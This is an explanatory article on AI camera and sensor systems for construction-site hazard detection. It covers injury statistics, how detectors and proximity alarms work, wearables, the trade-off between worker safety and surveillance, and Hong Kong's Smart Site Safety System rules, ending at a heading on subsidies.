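# AI Hazard Monitoring on Construction Sites: Worker Safety and Worker Surveillance

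## What is AI hazard monitoring, and why is it disputed?

AI hazard monitoring is the continuous or repeated use of cameras or sensors on a construction site, with software that analyzes their output to find dangerous conditions or acts. The cameras may be mounted on a crane or mast, and the sensors may be in a helmet, in a wristband or on the back of an excavator. When the software detects a missing helmet or a person in an exclusion zone (an area people must not enter, such as under a suspended load), it sends an alert to someone who can act. Construction firms buy these systems to prevent injuries, but the same equipment also records where people were and what they did, which is the source of most of the dispute.

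A hypothetical worker on the fifth floor of an unfinished concrete frame walks up to an open edge without a harness. A crew removed a section of guardrail there to land a pallet of blocks, and nobody has put it back. Software monitoring a camera on that floor detects a person, an open edge and no harness, and a few seconds later it alerts the supervisor's phone. In one outcome, the supervisor radios the foreman, the foreman shouts, the man steps back and somebody refits the rail. In the other, nobody reads the alert until evening, when a manager opens a clip of a recognisable man breaking a site rule, and the next morning his pass no longer opens the gate. Both outcomes use the same camera, software and image, and both can happen to the same man on the same day. What happens depends on who receives the alert and how fast, how long the firm keeps the clip, and what it lets managers do with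 it.

### Deaths and injuries in construction

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,034 deaths in private construction in 2024, the latest year with figures (*National Safety Stand-Down highlights fall hazards in construction*, 2026). Falls, slips and trips caused 389 of them, and 95.9% of those were falls to a lower level. The trade news site Construction Dive lists the other causes from the same count: 244 transport incidents, 187 exposures to harmful substances or environments, 161 "contact incidents", 46 violent acts, and 5 explosions and fires. The death rate was 9.2 per 100,000 full-time workers, compared with 3.3 across all American industries.

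Safety trainers sort the deaths differently, into four main hazards: falls; struck-by (a dropped tool, a swinging load, a reversing truck); caught-in or caught-between (a collapsing trench, the gap between an excavator and a wall); and electrocution. Safety+Health's *CPWR*, a news item on work by the Center for Construction Research and Training, reports that these hazards accounted for about 65% of American construction deaths from 2011 to 2021. The census headings do not match these four. The census counts a labourer hit by a truck on site under transport, along with a driver who dies in a highway crash. It counts electrocutions under harmful exposures, along with drug and alcohol overdoses, which made up 59.7% of deaths under that heading across all industries in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026). A camera on a mast might help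 prevent the death involving the reversing truck, but it cannot prevent the highway crash and probably cannot prevent the overdose, so monitoring could address only some of the deaths in the headline total.

American construction employers report slightly fewer non-fatal injuries per worker than private industry as a whole, even though construction's death rate is nearly three times the national rate. They reported 155,100 recordable cases in 2025, or 2.0 per 100 full-time workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). That rate was down from 2.2 the year before, and compares with 2.3 for all private industry. Construction accidents may be rarer but more severe, or employers may record fewer of the minor ones.

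British figures give some reason to doubt that construction injuries are fully recorded. *Construction statistics in Great Britain, 2025* (2025), from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, uses a household survey to estimate that 50,000 construction workers a year, or 2.5% of the workforce, suffer a non-fatal injury. About 29% of those injuries, or roughly 14,500, keep the worker off work for more than a week. Employers reported only 3,726 non-fatal injuries to employees in 2024/25. Part of the gap exists because the survey includes the self-employed and the employers' count does not, but HSE also warns that employers substantially under-report.

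Deaths are harder to leave out of the records. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) gives a provisional 25 construction deaths in the year to March 2026, against an annual average of 37 over five years. Falls from height caused more than half of the deaths in those five years. Construction Management's *Construction deaths halve in two years* (2026) puts the count at 51 two years earlier. HSE cautions that such small numbers vary considerably by chance from year to year.

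Construction deaths can rise even when accidents fall, as happened in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong Labour Department's *Occupational Safety and Health Statistics 2025* (2026) lists 2,425 construction accidents in 2025, down from 3,037, but 21 deaths, up from 14. Six of those workers died in falls from height, four died of asphyxiation, three were killed by falling objects, and two died trapped in or between objects; none died from electricity. In the first half of 2026, accidents fell again, from 1,153 to 1,098, while deaths rose from 5 to 15, according to the department's *Summary of Occupational Safety and Health Statistics of 1st Half of 2026* (2026).

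The three places cannot be ranked on this evidence. The Hong Kong department warns that reporting rules and definitions of the workforce differ between countries, and HSE leaves out road accidents that the American census includes.

### Why inspection by people leaves gaps

Construction sites usually rely on people to spot hazards. A safety officer walks the site with a checklist, foremen watch their own crews, and a government inspector visits occasionally. Each of them sees any one spot for only a few minutes. If a crew removes a guardrail at 10:00 and refits it at 10:30, a safety officer who passed at 9:00 won't know the edge was open.

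This problem is worse in construction than in factory work because the workplace keeps changing. A floor that was solid yesterday may have a hole for a duct today. Several trades also work at once and create hazards for one another, so an electrician may not know that the steel crew is lifting overhead. Occupational Health & Safety's *AI Is Transforming Construction Safety, but Implementation May Be the Biggest Risk* similarly describes an industry with constantly changing environments, several employers on one site and a highly mobile workforce.

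The American public health agency CDC (2026) notes that smaller worksites tend to have few safety staff and that about 70% of fatal falls happen in firms with ten or fewer employees. A small subcontractor on a large site may work under the main contractor's cameras, but a crew of four on a house roof probably has neither a safety officer nor a camera.

Public inspectors cannot fill the gap. A Hong Kong labour official told the South China Morning Post, in *Hong Kong may use drones to enforce worksite safety next year*, that construction already took more than half of the department's inspection effort. In New York, *Deadly Skyline* (2026), a report by the worker safety organisation NYCOSH, attributes part of the death toll to weakened enforcement. More than three-quarters of the sites where workers died had violations of federal safety rules, according to Construction Owners' *New York construction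 workers are still dying*, which covers the same report. This suggests that many of these sites were breaking existing rules, but inspectors search a site hard after a death, so an earlier visit might not have caught the fatal hazard.

Better monitoring also doesn't address some causes of accidents. Hong Kong industry representatives who called for reform in July 2026 blamed haste and wanted changes to tendering as well as safety management, according to RTHK's *Rushing culture must stop at construction sites* (2026). If a contractor wins a job with an impossible schedule, a camera can record the shortcuts that follow, but it doesn't change the schedule.

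### Who works on a site, and who answers to whom

A construction site rarely has only one employer. The client hires a main contractor to run the site, and the main contractor hires subcontractors for work such as groundworks, steel and wiring. Subcontractors may hire smaller firms, take on agency workers for busy periods, or pay self-employed tradespeople by the job. Many workers stay for days or weeks, then move to another site under a different main contractor. Some are migrants, who may not read the language on the safety notices and may depend on an employer for their right to stay in the country.

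Some of these workers die on the job at higher rates. HSE found that across all British industries, the fatal injury rate of the self-employed was about three times that of employees over the five years to March 2026, partly because the self-employed are concentrated in dangerous trades such as construction. In the United States, the fatal injury rate across all industries in 2024 was 4.3 per 100,000 for Hispanic or Latino workers, compared with 3.3 for all workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,229 deaths among Hispanic or Latino workers that year, 842 of them foreign-born.

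An agency pays the man at the open edge, and a subcontractor's foreman tells him each morning what to do. The main contractor put up the camera, and a software vendor may hold the clip on its servers. The main contractor cannot dismiss him because it is not his employer, but it controls the gate and can tell the subcontractor not to bring him back. If it does, the subcontractor asks the agency for somebody else, and if the agency has no other work that week, he has lost his job although no firm has dismissed him. It is not obvious which of the four he should ask for the footage, or who would hear an appeal. The clip is also only a partial account of what went wrong. It shows him without a harness, but it may not show the crew that took out the rail or the planner who sent the blocks to that floor.

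### Where monitoring stands among the protections

Safety professionals rank protections in a *hierarchy of controls*. The best is to remove the hazard, and the next best is to replace it with a lesser one. Engineering controls come third and put something physical between people and the danger. Administrative controls, such as training, permits and supervision, come fourth, and personal protective equipment (PPE), such as helmets, high-visibility vests and harnesses, comes last. The order reflects how far each protection relies on people doing the right thing every time. CDC applies the hierarchy to falls. The most effective measure is to avoid work at height where possible, for instance by assembling a roof section on the ground. Guardrails and safe access come next, then training, with PPE for whatever danger remains. Unlike a guardrail, a harness protects only a worker who puts it on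 and clips it to a sound anchor.

Most hazard monitoring sits low in this ranking. A camera that flags a missing harness is a kind of supervision that enforces the use of PPE. A proximity alert warns that a person and a machine are too close, but the driver still has to brake. A detector that stops the excavator automatically ranks higher, close to an engineering control, because nobody has to react. Monitoring can also help indirectly. If alerts show forty people a week at the same open edge, a manager has a strong argument for a permanent rail, although someone still has to fit it. Occupational Health & Safety warns against treating monitoring as protection in itself, since detection leaves the underlying danger in place and may draw attention away from planning and engineering.

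### How to measure a system and a site

Suppose workers on a site go to an open edge without a harness 100 times in one month. The system sends 120 alerts, and 80 of them are correct.

- A *miss* is a real hazard that the system does not report. Here there are 20, perhaps including a man whom a stack of plasterboard hid from the camera.
- A *false alarm* is an alert when there is no hazard. Here there are 40, some of them perhaps for harnesses of the same colour as the jacket underneath.
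- *Recall* is the share of real hazards that the system reports: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- *Precision* is the share of alerts that are correct: 80 out of 120, or about 67%.

A firm can work out precision by checking the alerts it received. Recall is harder to measure because a missed case produces no alert, so someone has to find the 100 real cases by other means.

These numbers describe the detector. The standard American measure of a site's safety is the *recordable injury rate*, which is the number of work injuries needing more than first aid, multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the total hours worked. The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 people work at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A site with 100 full-time workers and two such injuries in a year has a rate of 2.0, the same as American construction as a whole in 2025. One fewer injury would halve that rate. Deaths are so rare that,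 at the national rate, a site of that size would average one about every 109 years. A year of injury figures from a single site therefore shows little about how safe it is.

This is why firms like *leading indicators*, measurements taken before anyone is hurt, such as the weekly number of people at an open edge without a harness. Monitoring produces many such counts, but they need careful interpretation because they also drop when someone moves the camera or when workers learn where it points. Occupational Health & Safety similarly criticizes firms that judge a system by how many violations it logs, which measures the system's activity and not necessarily anyone's safety.

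### The dispute

Supporters argue that monitoring fills gaps in inspection, since a camera can watch a fifth-floor edge all day and report hazards that no person would otherwise have noticed. The Texas Department of Insurance's *The role of video analytics in construction safety* makes this case, listing alerts for workers near edges without harnesses, near live wires or too close to moving vehicles. Hong Kong's development secretary, Bernadette Linn, promised in August 2026 to keep pushing the city's Smart Site Safety System as the year's deaths mounted, according to TVB News' *HK recorded 15 fatal industrial accidents this year* (2026). Supporters also argue that foremen have always watched workers, and that a machine that does so more consistently is an improvement.

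Critics reply that cameras, unlike a foreman's glance, leave a searchable record. They say this surveillance is hard to refuse because it is presented as a safety measure, so a worker who objects to the camera seems to be objecting to his own protection. They also doubt that the benefit is proven, and the Texas page lists hazards but gives no figures on injuries prevented. They think it is not a coincidence that the technology often detects a worker's lapse but seldom the decision that put him in danger.

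The two sides disagree most about other uses of the footage. Occupational Health & Safety reports that workers accept the systems more readily when employers make clear that the purpose is to find hazards, not to monitor productivity. The Texas page recommends using the same cameras to spot bottlenecks and reduce delays. Supporters can see this as an added benefit, while critics see it as the reason to distrust the stated safety purpose.

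## How do the cameras and sensors recognise a hazard?

Monitoring equipment detects conditions that usually accompany danger, such as a bare head or a gap of less than five metres between a person and a loader. Software then checks them against a rule that somebody wrote. For the camera covering the open edge on the fifth floor, this takes several steps, and an error at any step can cause a missed hazard or a false alarm.

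### From video frame to alert

Singapore's Ministry of Manpower, in *Video surveillance system (VSS) for construction sector*, requires site cameras to record at least 12 frames (still images) a second at 1920 by 1080 pixels. Detail drops quickly with distance. If the camera's view is 60 metres wide where the crew is standing, each metre gets 32 pixels, so a helmet is about ten pixels across and a harness strap one or two. Software may also shrink the frame before analysing it. Adil, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification*, shrank theirs to 640 by 640 pixels, which would leave that helmet about three pixels wide.

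Each frame goes to an *object detector*, a model that draws boxes around the objects it was trained to find and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. To train one, people mark objects by hand on thousands of images, and the model adjusts until its boxes match theirs. Adil and colleagues used 10,568 marked images of workers and ten kinds of heavy machine. For each object, their detector outputs the box's centre, width and height, a label such as "worker" or "excavator", and the confidence score. Images of some events, such as falls, are scarce because staging them would be dangerous, so Lee and Lee (2023), in *Construction Site Safety Management*, simulated falls in a video-game engine.

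A detector recognises only the kinds of objects it has been trained to recognise. CarryAI's *AI Video Analytics Solution for Site Safety Monitoring*, a vendor's leaflet, warns that the product does not recognise Hong Kong's anti-heat-stress uniform as a safety vest. A worker who changes into the summer uniform could set off an alert for a missing vest.

The firm or its vendor also chooses a *confidence threshold*, and the software discards every box that scores below it. With a lower threshold for people, the software misses fewer people but mistakes more tarpaulins for them. Lowering the threshold for helmets makes it miss more bare heads, because it accepts doubtful helmets. Sriram, Mokaria and Singh (2026), in *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification*, set the threshold as low as 0.15 because a second model checks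 the results later.

*Tracking* links the boxes from one frame to the next. The software predicts where each person will be from his recent movement, looks for a new box near that position with a similar appearance, and gives the linked boxes a number, such as "worker 3". Sriram and colleagues also store a numerical summary of each worker's appearance so that the system can give him the same number when he comes back from lunch. But people in identical vests and helmets look much alike, and the researchers have not tested this part of the system on crowded footage. If the software confuses two workers, it may add one worker's violations to the other's record.

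The software then applies a rule, which for a missing helmet may be "a person box that contains no helmet box". Sriram and colleagues assign a helmet to a worker if the helmet's centre lies inside the worker's box, but this can still fail when two people stand close together and their boxes overlap. *Vision-enabled detection of safety helmet compliance in construction zones* (2026) describes a variant that locates faces and helmets in the same image and presumably depends on workers facing the camera. For an exclusion zone, the software checks whether the bottom of the person's box, where the feet should be, lies inside an outline on the image. Under the Construction Industry Council's *Sample Specification for Provision of Site Safety Monitoring Services Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a set of model contract clauses from Hong Kong, a user can draw that outline on the screen, or the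 software can work it out from a row of plastic barriers.

The rule for the man on the fifth floor is harder to apply because the software has to find a person, an open edge and a harness, and ideally the line from the harness to its anchor. If it got each of the four right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all four right about 66% of the time.

Detectors make many errors that last a single frame, for instance when a worker bends down and his helmet disappears behind his shoulder. A *persistence filter* holds back the alert until the violation has lasted for a set time. Suppose the detector misses a worn helmet in 5% of frames. If the errors were independent, five in a row would occur about three times in ten million. But glare that hides a helmet in one frame usually hides it in the next, so the filter helps less than this calculation suggests. The filter also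 delays alerts. CarryAI's product raises a "fall alarm" after someone has been lying down for 15 seconds, and an "idling alarm" after 15 seconds without activity. A 15-second delay is reasonable when a worker has collapsed, but far too long when a truck is reversing towards him.

When a violation passes the filter, the software sends the alert and saves a clip. The Construction Industry Council's clauses call for a sound or light near the workers and the machine operator and, at the same time, a text message, email or app notification to the contractor's safety staff and the client's site staff. The clip runs from one minute before the violation to one after, so the system has to record all the time. The client may also watch live. For example, the Hong Kong Housing Authority (2024) tells contractors to send continuous encrypted video to a platform for its contract manager.

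The Hong Kong Institution of Engineers' *Practical Approaches to Smart Site Safety System (4S) Adoption* gives the most detailed account of what happens after a hazard is detected, and sorts alerts into three tiers. A missing helmet triggers a notification and, if it happens again, coaching from a supervisor. A worker near a moving machine sets off a siren and messages to the safety officer and supervisors. If someone is under a suspended load, the operator should halt the lift if possible, and a manager or safety officer must go to the spot. The guide also recommends recording when staff acknowledged and resolved each alert, and counting repeated unsafe acts by zone, trade and contractor.

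### Turning pixels into metres

An exclusion zone is often a distance in metres, but a box in an image has a position only in pixels. To convert one into the other with a single camera, software usually assumes that the ground is flat and that the person's feet are at the bottom of the box. The installer enters the camera's height and tilt, or marks several points on the ground with known positions, and the software calculates where the line of sight through any pixel meets the ground. For a camera at height *h* and a line of sight that slopes down at an angle *θ* below the horizontal, the distance is

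*d* = *h* / tan *θ*

A camera 3 metres up on a machine, with a man's feet 37 degrees below the horizontal, gives a distance of 4 metres.

If a stack of pipes blocks the camera's view of the lowest metre of the man, which is called *occlusion*, the detector draws a box that ends at his waist. The line of sight through his waist reaches the ground 6 metres from the camera, so the software places him two metres too far away and outside a five-metre zone. If an obstacle hides a person up to a height *z*, the software multiplies the true distance by *h* / (*h* − *z*). The pipes add 50% to the estimated distance with the camera at 3 metres, but would add only about 5% with the camera on a 20-metre mast, which is a good reason to mount cameras high.

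The flat-ground assumption also fails on slopes, in trenches and on half-built floors. Occlusion also causes simpler failures, since the detector draws no box around a worker who is completely hidden. Sahraoui's master's thesis, *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025), adds that few labelled images of partly hidden objects exist for training.

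Some systems measure depth directly. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and a near object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. *Feedback Driven Multi Stereo Vision System for Real-Time Event Analysis* (2025) describes a construction site trial of such cameras in which an alarm sounded when workers left a designated zone near an excavator. *Learning-based safety lifting monitoring system for cranes on construction sites* (2025) combines an object detector with a point cloud, a set of measured 3D positions, to find people in the danger zone below a prefabricated building module hanging from a crane. These methods can calculate a distance without a view of the person's feet, but they still need a clear view of some part of the person.

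### Putting a written rule to an image

A detector trained on helmets and vests cannot report an uncovered hole in the floor until someone collects and labels pictures of holes. A *vision-language model* takes images and text together and answers in words. It has already been trained on a huge range of pictures and text, so a safety manager can turn a site rule into a question, such as "Is anyone in this image near an unprotected edge without a harness?", and cover a new hazard by writing another question. Sahraoui tested two small models this way, asking about written safety rules without training the models further.

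The approach suits hazards that depend on how people and objects relate to one another. A worker, a pallet and a slab edge may each be harmless alone, and a detector's list of boxes does not show that the worker is leaning over the edge to pull the pallet in. Adil and colleagues gave their models four written categories: missing PPE, fall risks, the risk of being struck or crushed, and unsafe surroundings such as exposed reinforcing bars or standing water. A detector would need many separate classes to cover unsafe surroundings.

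A firm can add a new hazard without labelling more training data, but it still needs labelled examples to check the model's answers. The wording of the hazard also matters, because the model has to interpret a phrase like "near an edge", and two managers might disagree about whether three metres counts.

Vision-language models can also *hallucinate*, or produce a plausible statement that the image does not support. Adil and colleagues tried to prevent this by first running an ordinary detector and adding its results to the question as text, with a label and coordinates for each worker and machine. Their best model then raised fewer false alarms but missed more real hazards.

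Sriram and colleagues prompt the same model three times. In the first pass, it acts as a field inspector and watches the video without any detector results. In the second, it acts as a senior safety officer and gets the video and the detector's boxes, but not the inspector's notes. The third pass compares both sets of notes with the detector's scores and writes the final assessment, marking each item of PPE as present, absent or unclear. It can reject the inspector's findings only for a specific reason. If only the detector flagged a violation, the third pass keeps it at a score of 0.70 or more and drops it below 0.40. The first two passes use different evidence, but because they use the same model, they probably share many blind spots.

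### A fast detector on site and a larger model in the cloud

The main reason not to use a vision-language model for everything is that it is slow. The small models that Adil and colleagues tested took about 2.5 seconds per image, while the detector added only 2.5 milliseconds. Better hardware narrows that gap, but a site with dozens of cameras would still need a lot of it.

The Hong Kong Institution of Engineers recommends two layers. A small detector on site checks every camera for missing PPE, people close to machines and entry into zones. When it finds something dangerous or ambiguous, it sends selected frames or a clip to a larger vision-language model in the cloud, which interprets the scene and filters out false alarms. Its guide sets a target of under 250 milliseconds from image capture to result for near-real-time feedback, and allows up to five seconds for questions to a language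 model that include an image. Sirens and warning lights should keep working if the internet connection fails.

In this arrangement, the larger model can reject a false alarm but cannot correct a miss, because it never receives the frames in which the detector found nothing. A firm could also send it a random sample of those frames. Sriram and colleagues avoid the problem by having the model review whole videos after the shift has ended. Their system can show a manager that six people worked at an open edge, and it lists workers with repeated violations, but it cannot warn anyone in time.

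The institution also recommends that the software provide information and advice, and that only authorised safety officers decide whether to stop work, record a breach or start disciplinary action.

### Detecting people near machines

A camera on a mast often has no view of the ground behind a loader, so manufacturers also fit cameras to the machine. The British contractor Balfour Beatty's *Human Form Recognition Camera Specification* (2026) requires these cameras to cover two detection zones. Around large excavators and wheeled loaders, the outer zone starts 5 metres from the machine and the inner zone starts at 2 metres. Around articulated dump trucks and graders, the zones start at 10 and 5 metres. A person in the outer zone triggers beeps in the cab, which change to a repeated spoken warning such as "Person Detected" if the person is in the inner zone. In both zones, an external loudspeaker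 also warns the person on foot.

Other products scale their alarms similarly. Caterpillar sells a three-zone rear camera kit that fits machines of any brand, and the warnings on John Deere's loaders escalate as the machine nears an object, according to Equipment World's *Deere Adds SmartDetect Digital Obstacle Detection for Wheel Loaders (Video)*. The loaders use stereo cameras to judge depth, as Construction Equipment's *John Deere Adds SmartDetect to Select Loaders* (2024) explains.

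Some machines also stop automatically. An excavator works beside heaps of soil, so a brake that reacted to every nearby object would make it unusable. KHL's *The evolution of construction site safety* describes Develon's E-Stop system, which uses six cameras to distinguish people from objects and three radar sensors to measure distance.

A tower crane's danger zone moves with its hook. The Hong Kong Institution of Engineers recommends a danger zone at least 7 metres in radius around the hook, a caution zone out to 10 metres, and a critical alarm when someone is within 3 metres of a moving load. It also recommends recording how quickly the crane operator reacted and how long the crane took to stop, so the system measures the operator's performance as well as that of the person who entered the zone.

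Machine cameras also produce evidence about workers. Balfour Beatty requires a still image that highlights the person who entered the zone, with the time and location. For more serious events, it also requires a clip from five seconds before to five seconds after. The system does not store these records while the operator has the controls isolated. The firm says it aims to warn the operator and to check that people follow their training about where not to walk. John Deere's *Jobsite Safety Solutions* offers customers phone access to recordings of near misses, which they can use to coach the crew.

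Radio tags can detect a worker whom a camera cannot, such as someone behind a skip. Global Highways describes a system in which every worker carries a tag and each machine has a detection zone of between 2 and 10 metres. If a tag enters the zone, the system warns the operator and the tag vibrates. The idea dates back to at least 2018, when CH2M's *Proximity Warning Sensors* covered a version with an antenna on the back of the helmet.

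Bluetooth tag systems commonly estimate distance from signal strength, which falls with distance but also when a body or a steel column gets in the way. Ultra-wideband tags send very short pulses and measure their travel time. Radio waves cover about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so precise timing gives a precise distance, although steel can still reflect or block the pulses. With several fixed receivers, either kind of tag can place a worker on a site plan. *Smart sites, safer lives* (De Mori, 2026) describes a Spanish renovation site where the crane operator could see workers' positions live, and a worker's helmet vibrated when he came too close.

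A tag system detects tags, so it misses a visitor without one or a worker whose tag has a flat battery. The firm can also link a tag's number to a name, whereas identifying a person from a camera image depends on somebody recognising them.

### How much time does an alert leave?

Hong Kong's rules require alerts on mobile machines and tower cranes to reach both the operator and the person in danger (Hong Kong Buildings Department, 2024). Either can prevent the accident, but only if the alert comes early enough.

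Take a wheeled loader that reverses at 10 kilometres an hour, or 2.8 metres a second, towards a man who is standing still with his back to it. The alert radius is 5 metres, as in Balfour Beatty's outer zone. Assume that the system needs 0.25 seconds to raise the alarm, that the operator needs 1.5 seconds to react and brake, and that the loader then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is

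stopping distance = *v* × (*t*ₛ + *t*ᵣ) + *v*² / 2*a*

where *v* is the speed, *t*ₛ the system's delay, *t*ᵣ the operator's reaction time and *a* the braking rate. The loader travels 0.7 metres before the alarm sounds, 4.2 metres while the operator reacts and 1.5 metres under braking, or 6.4 metres altogether. It hits the man, and would have needed another 1.4 metres to stop short of him.

With a radius of 10 metres, the loader would stop 3.6 metres short, which at 2.8 metres a second is 1.3 seconds of spare warning time. Halving the speed to 5 kilometres an hour also works, because the loader then needs only 2.8 metres to stop. A 5-metre radius would leave 2.2 metres, or about 1.6 seconds. That margin disappears if the man is walking towards the loader at a normal pace, because he covers more than 3 metres while it is stopping.

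The loader covers most of its stopping distance before the driver brakes, which is the argument for automatic braking. If the loader braked itself as soon as the system detected the man, it would stop within 2.2 metres at 10 kilometres an hour, well inside the 5-metre radius. The real distances depend on the machine, its load and the ground, and all of them would be longer on wet clay.

The example also shows why a proximity alert cannot use much of a persistence filter: at this speed, every extra half second of checking uses up 1.4 metres. A larger radius makes up for the delay, but on a tight site it also includes people working safely nearby, so the alarm sounds more often. Balfour Beatty plans a separate zone setting for compact urban sites by March 2027.

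### Wearables and what firms infer from them

Smart helmets and wristbands monitor the worker wearing them. According to an article published by Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), they track location, detect when someone stands still, measure body temperature and heart rate, and warn of moving machines or restricted areas. The Hong Kong Institution of Engineers also lists an emergency button and optional fall detection, and recommends a device for every worker on the site.

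These devices detect accidents and illnesses only indirectly. A motion sensor records acceleration, and software infers a fall from a moment of near-weightlessness followed by a jolt and then stillness. A worker who jumps off a low wall and sits down may produce a similar pattern. Stillness alone is more ambiguous. A collapsed worker and a resting one give nearly the same reading, so a supervisor or first aider has to go and look.

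Wristbands that measure heart rate and skin temperature are meant to detect heat strain. A high pulse in a worker who is barely moving on a hot day is a reason to send him into the shade, but anxiety, caffeine or a heart condition can also raise his pulse. Skin temperature can differ considerably from core temperature, which is what matters in heatstroke. A fixed alarm threshold will therefore work better for some workers than others.

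Fatigue is the hazard these systems infer least directly. Software may estimate it from patterns in pulse and movement or, for drivers, from the face. One product on a 2024 list from the Construction Industry Council points an infra-red camera at the machine operator and alerts the operator and site management when it detects unsafe or abnormal behaviour.

A smart harness has a narrower task. According to the EMSD article, it checks whether the worker has attached it correctly to an anchor point, and if not, it sounds an alarm and notifies the person in charge. This is the detail a distant camera is most likely to miss. The harness could warn a man on the fifth floor who had not clipped on, but only if he was wearing it.

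Health and location data become more revealing when the firm combines them. The Hong Kong Institution of Engineers recommends linking each device to the worker's name, trade, employer and attendance, and storing how long the worker stood still and when they last moved. A first aider needs some of this data to find an injured worker, but a manager could use the same record to measure workers' breaks.

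The table below compares the main types, though individual products differ. Its last two columns are based mostly on the Hong Kong Institution of Engineers' recommendations and, for machine-mounted cameras, on Balfour Beatty's requirements.

| Type | Can sense | Cannot sense | Identifies a person? | What it stores | Who receives the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera with object detector | Missing helmets and vests; entry into a zone; people near vehicles | Anything out of view or outside its trained classes; often, whether a harness is clipped on | Not by name, but a clip may show a recognisable face unless the firm blurs it | Image, clip, time, zone, confidence score, response times | Nearby workers, safety officer, supervisors; sometimes the client's staff |
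| Vision-language model reviewing camera images | Hazards that a written rule describes, including how people and objects relate | Anything out of view; brief events between the images it receives | As above; some systems also write a report on each tracked worker | Image or clip, written description, suggested action, the officer's decision | Safety officer, who decides what to do |
| Camera or radar on a machine | People close to the machine | People behind obstacles or beyond the zone; hazards elsewhere on site | A camera clip may; radar alone does not | Time, location, zone, still image, short clip | Operator and the person on foot at once; managers later |
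| Tower-crane zone system | People near or under a load | People hidden from its cameras, unless they wear tags; often, a badly tied load | Yes, if workers wear tags; otherwise only through the images | Hook position, intrusion time, clip, operator's reaction time | Crane operator, people below, safety officer, site management |
| Radio tag | Tagged workers near a machine or in a restricted area, even behind obstacles | Anyone without a working tag; what a worker is doing or wearing | Yes, through the tag number | Position, time, zone entries | Wearer, operator, supervisor |
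| Health and motion wearable | Falls, long stillness, high pulse or temperature, emergency calls | The cause of a reading; open edges and other hazards around the wearer | Yes | Name, employer, location, movement, pulse, temperature | Wearer, safety officer, supervisor, first aider |
| Camera facing the machine operator | Signs of drowsiness or distraction | People outside the cab; the reason for the behaviour | Yes, if the firm records who drove the machine | Alert record for safety training; images in some products | Operator; site management in some products |

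## Where are these systems used, and who requires them?

Hong Kong's government requires most of the equipment described above on its own larger construction contracts, and requires two kinds of this equipment on larger private sites. Singapore requires cameras on larger sites, and a public client in Shenzhen is introducing tracking helmets on all its projects. Contractors such as Balfour Beatty, Skanska and NCC have voluntarily adopted or tested systems in Britain, the United States and Sweden.

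### Hong Kong's public works

Hong Kong's Smart Site Safety System, or 4S, consists of smart devices, a network that carries their data, and a central platform where staff see the alerts, according to the Digital Policy Office's *Smart Site Safety System*. The Development Bureau, which oversees public works, began trials in 2020, and the first phase covered eight contracts. The bureau reported that at one site, a desalination plant, helmets and watches warned workers who strayed into a danger zone, and an alarm sounded if someone stayed too long in a confined space.

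Since February 2023, contractors have had to adopt the full system on public works contracts above HK$30 million (about US$3.8 million). The Development Bureau's *LCQ13*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2026, says contractors must review the system every month with the client's resident site staff, who check during inspections that it is in use.

The Hong Kong Institution of Engineers lists ten components. Four of them are AI cameras, wearables, alerts around mobile machines and alerts around tower-crane loads. The central platform is the fifth, and the rest are less familiar:

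- Electronic locks on places such as lift shafts and electrical boxes record who opened them, and set off an alarm if someone forces them.
- A QR code on each ladder, power tool or machine leads to its inspection record, and the software flags an expired certificate.
- Digital permits cover dangerous jobs such as welding. If a permit runs out and nobody has closed it, the site agent gets an alert and someone must check that the workers have left.
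- Gas detectors in confined spaces measure oxygen, carbon monoxide and other gases, and sound a local alarm even if the connection to the platform fails.
- Virtual-reality training puts workers through simulated accidents.

Several of these do not monitor anyone's behaviour. A locked lift shaft keeps people out even if nobody reads an alert, so it ranks above a camera in the hierarchy of controls. The gas detectors guard against asphyxiation, which a camera on a mast would not detect until someone had collapsed, if at all.

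In July 2026, Hong Kong's Development Bureau added three device types to its requirements for public works to cover more high-risk operations, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Construction Safety Week 2026 promotes site safety* (2026). The development secretary, Bernadette Linn, wants the system to become standard on every site in the city.

### A narrower rule for private sites

*Construction site safety promoted* (2024), a government announcement, described adoption of the system on private sites as relatively low. The Buildings Department, which approves building plans, has since required private sites to use two of the system's ten components, the alerts for mobile machines and for tower cranes.

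The rule took effect in July 2024 for superstructures, the parts of buildings above the foundations. The Buildings Department's *Extension of Adopting Smart Site Safety System for Qualified Supervision* (2025) extended it from 1 July 2025 to demolition, excavation, foundations and structural alterations. It covers projects above HK$30 million that use mobile machines or tower cranes. The department imposes the duty when it approves plans or consents to the start of work, so a project that already had both the approval and the consent could continue without the alerts unless its plans changed substantially.

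The sensors must cover the whole area around a machine, and the danger zone should normally extend at least 2 metres from any part of it. The safety officer can adapt the zone or the equipment to a cramped site. One of the contractor's technical staff must check the alerts every day, and a more senior colleague must check them every week. If a contractor doesn't comply, the Buildings Department generally starts with an advisory letter, but a conviction can bring a fine of up to HK$150,000 and a year in prison. The rule excludes machines that stay on site for less than a day, such as concrete mixers, as well as forklifts and lorries, although reversing vehicles are one of the hazards that these systems detect best.

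The private-site rule does not require AI. The contractor can choose any method that alerts both the operator and the person in danger. Radio receivers on the machine and tags on workers' helmets would satisfy the rule, as would cameras with person recognition.

The rule also does not require a central platform or any recording, so a contractor can comply with a device that sounds an alarm and stores nothing. On public works, however, where the government is the client, the engineers' guide interprets the Development Bureau's circular as requiring photographs and video clips each time someone enters a machine's danger zone.

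The two alerts required by law also would not detect the man at the open edge on the fifth floor unless a machine or a crane's load were nearby. An AI camera might detect him, but private contractors can choose whether to install one.

### Subsidies and labels

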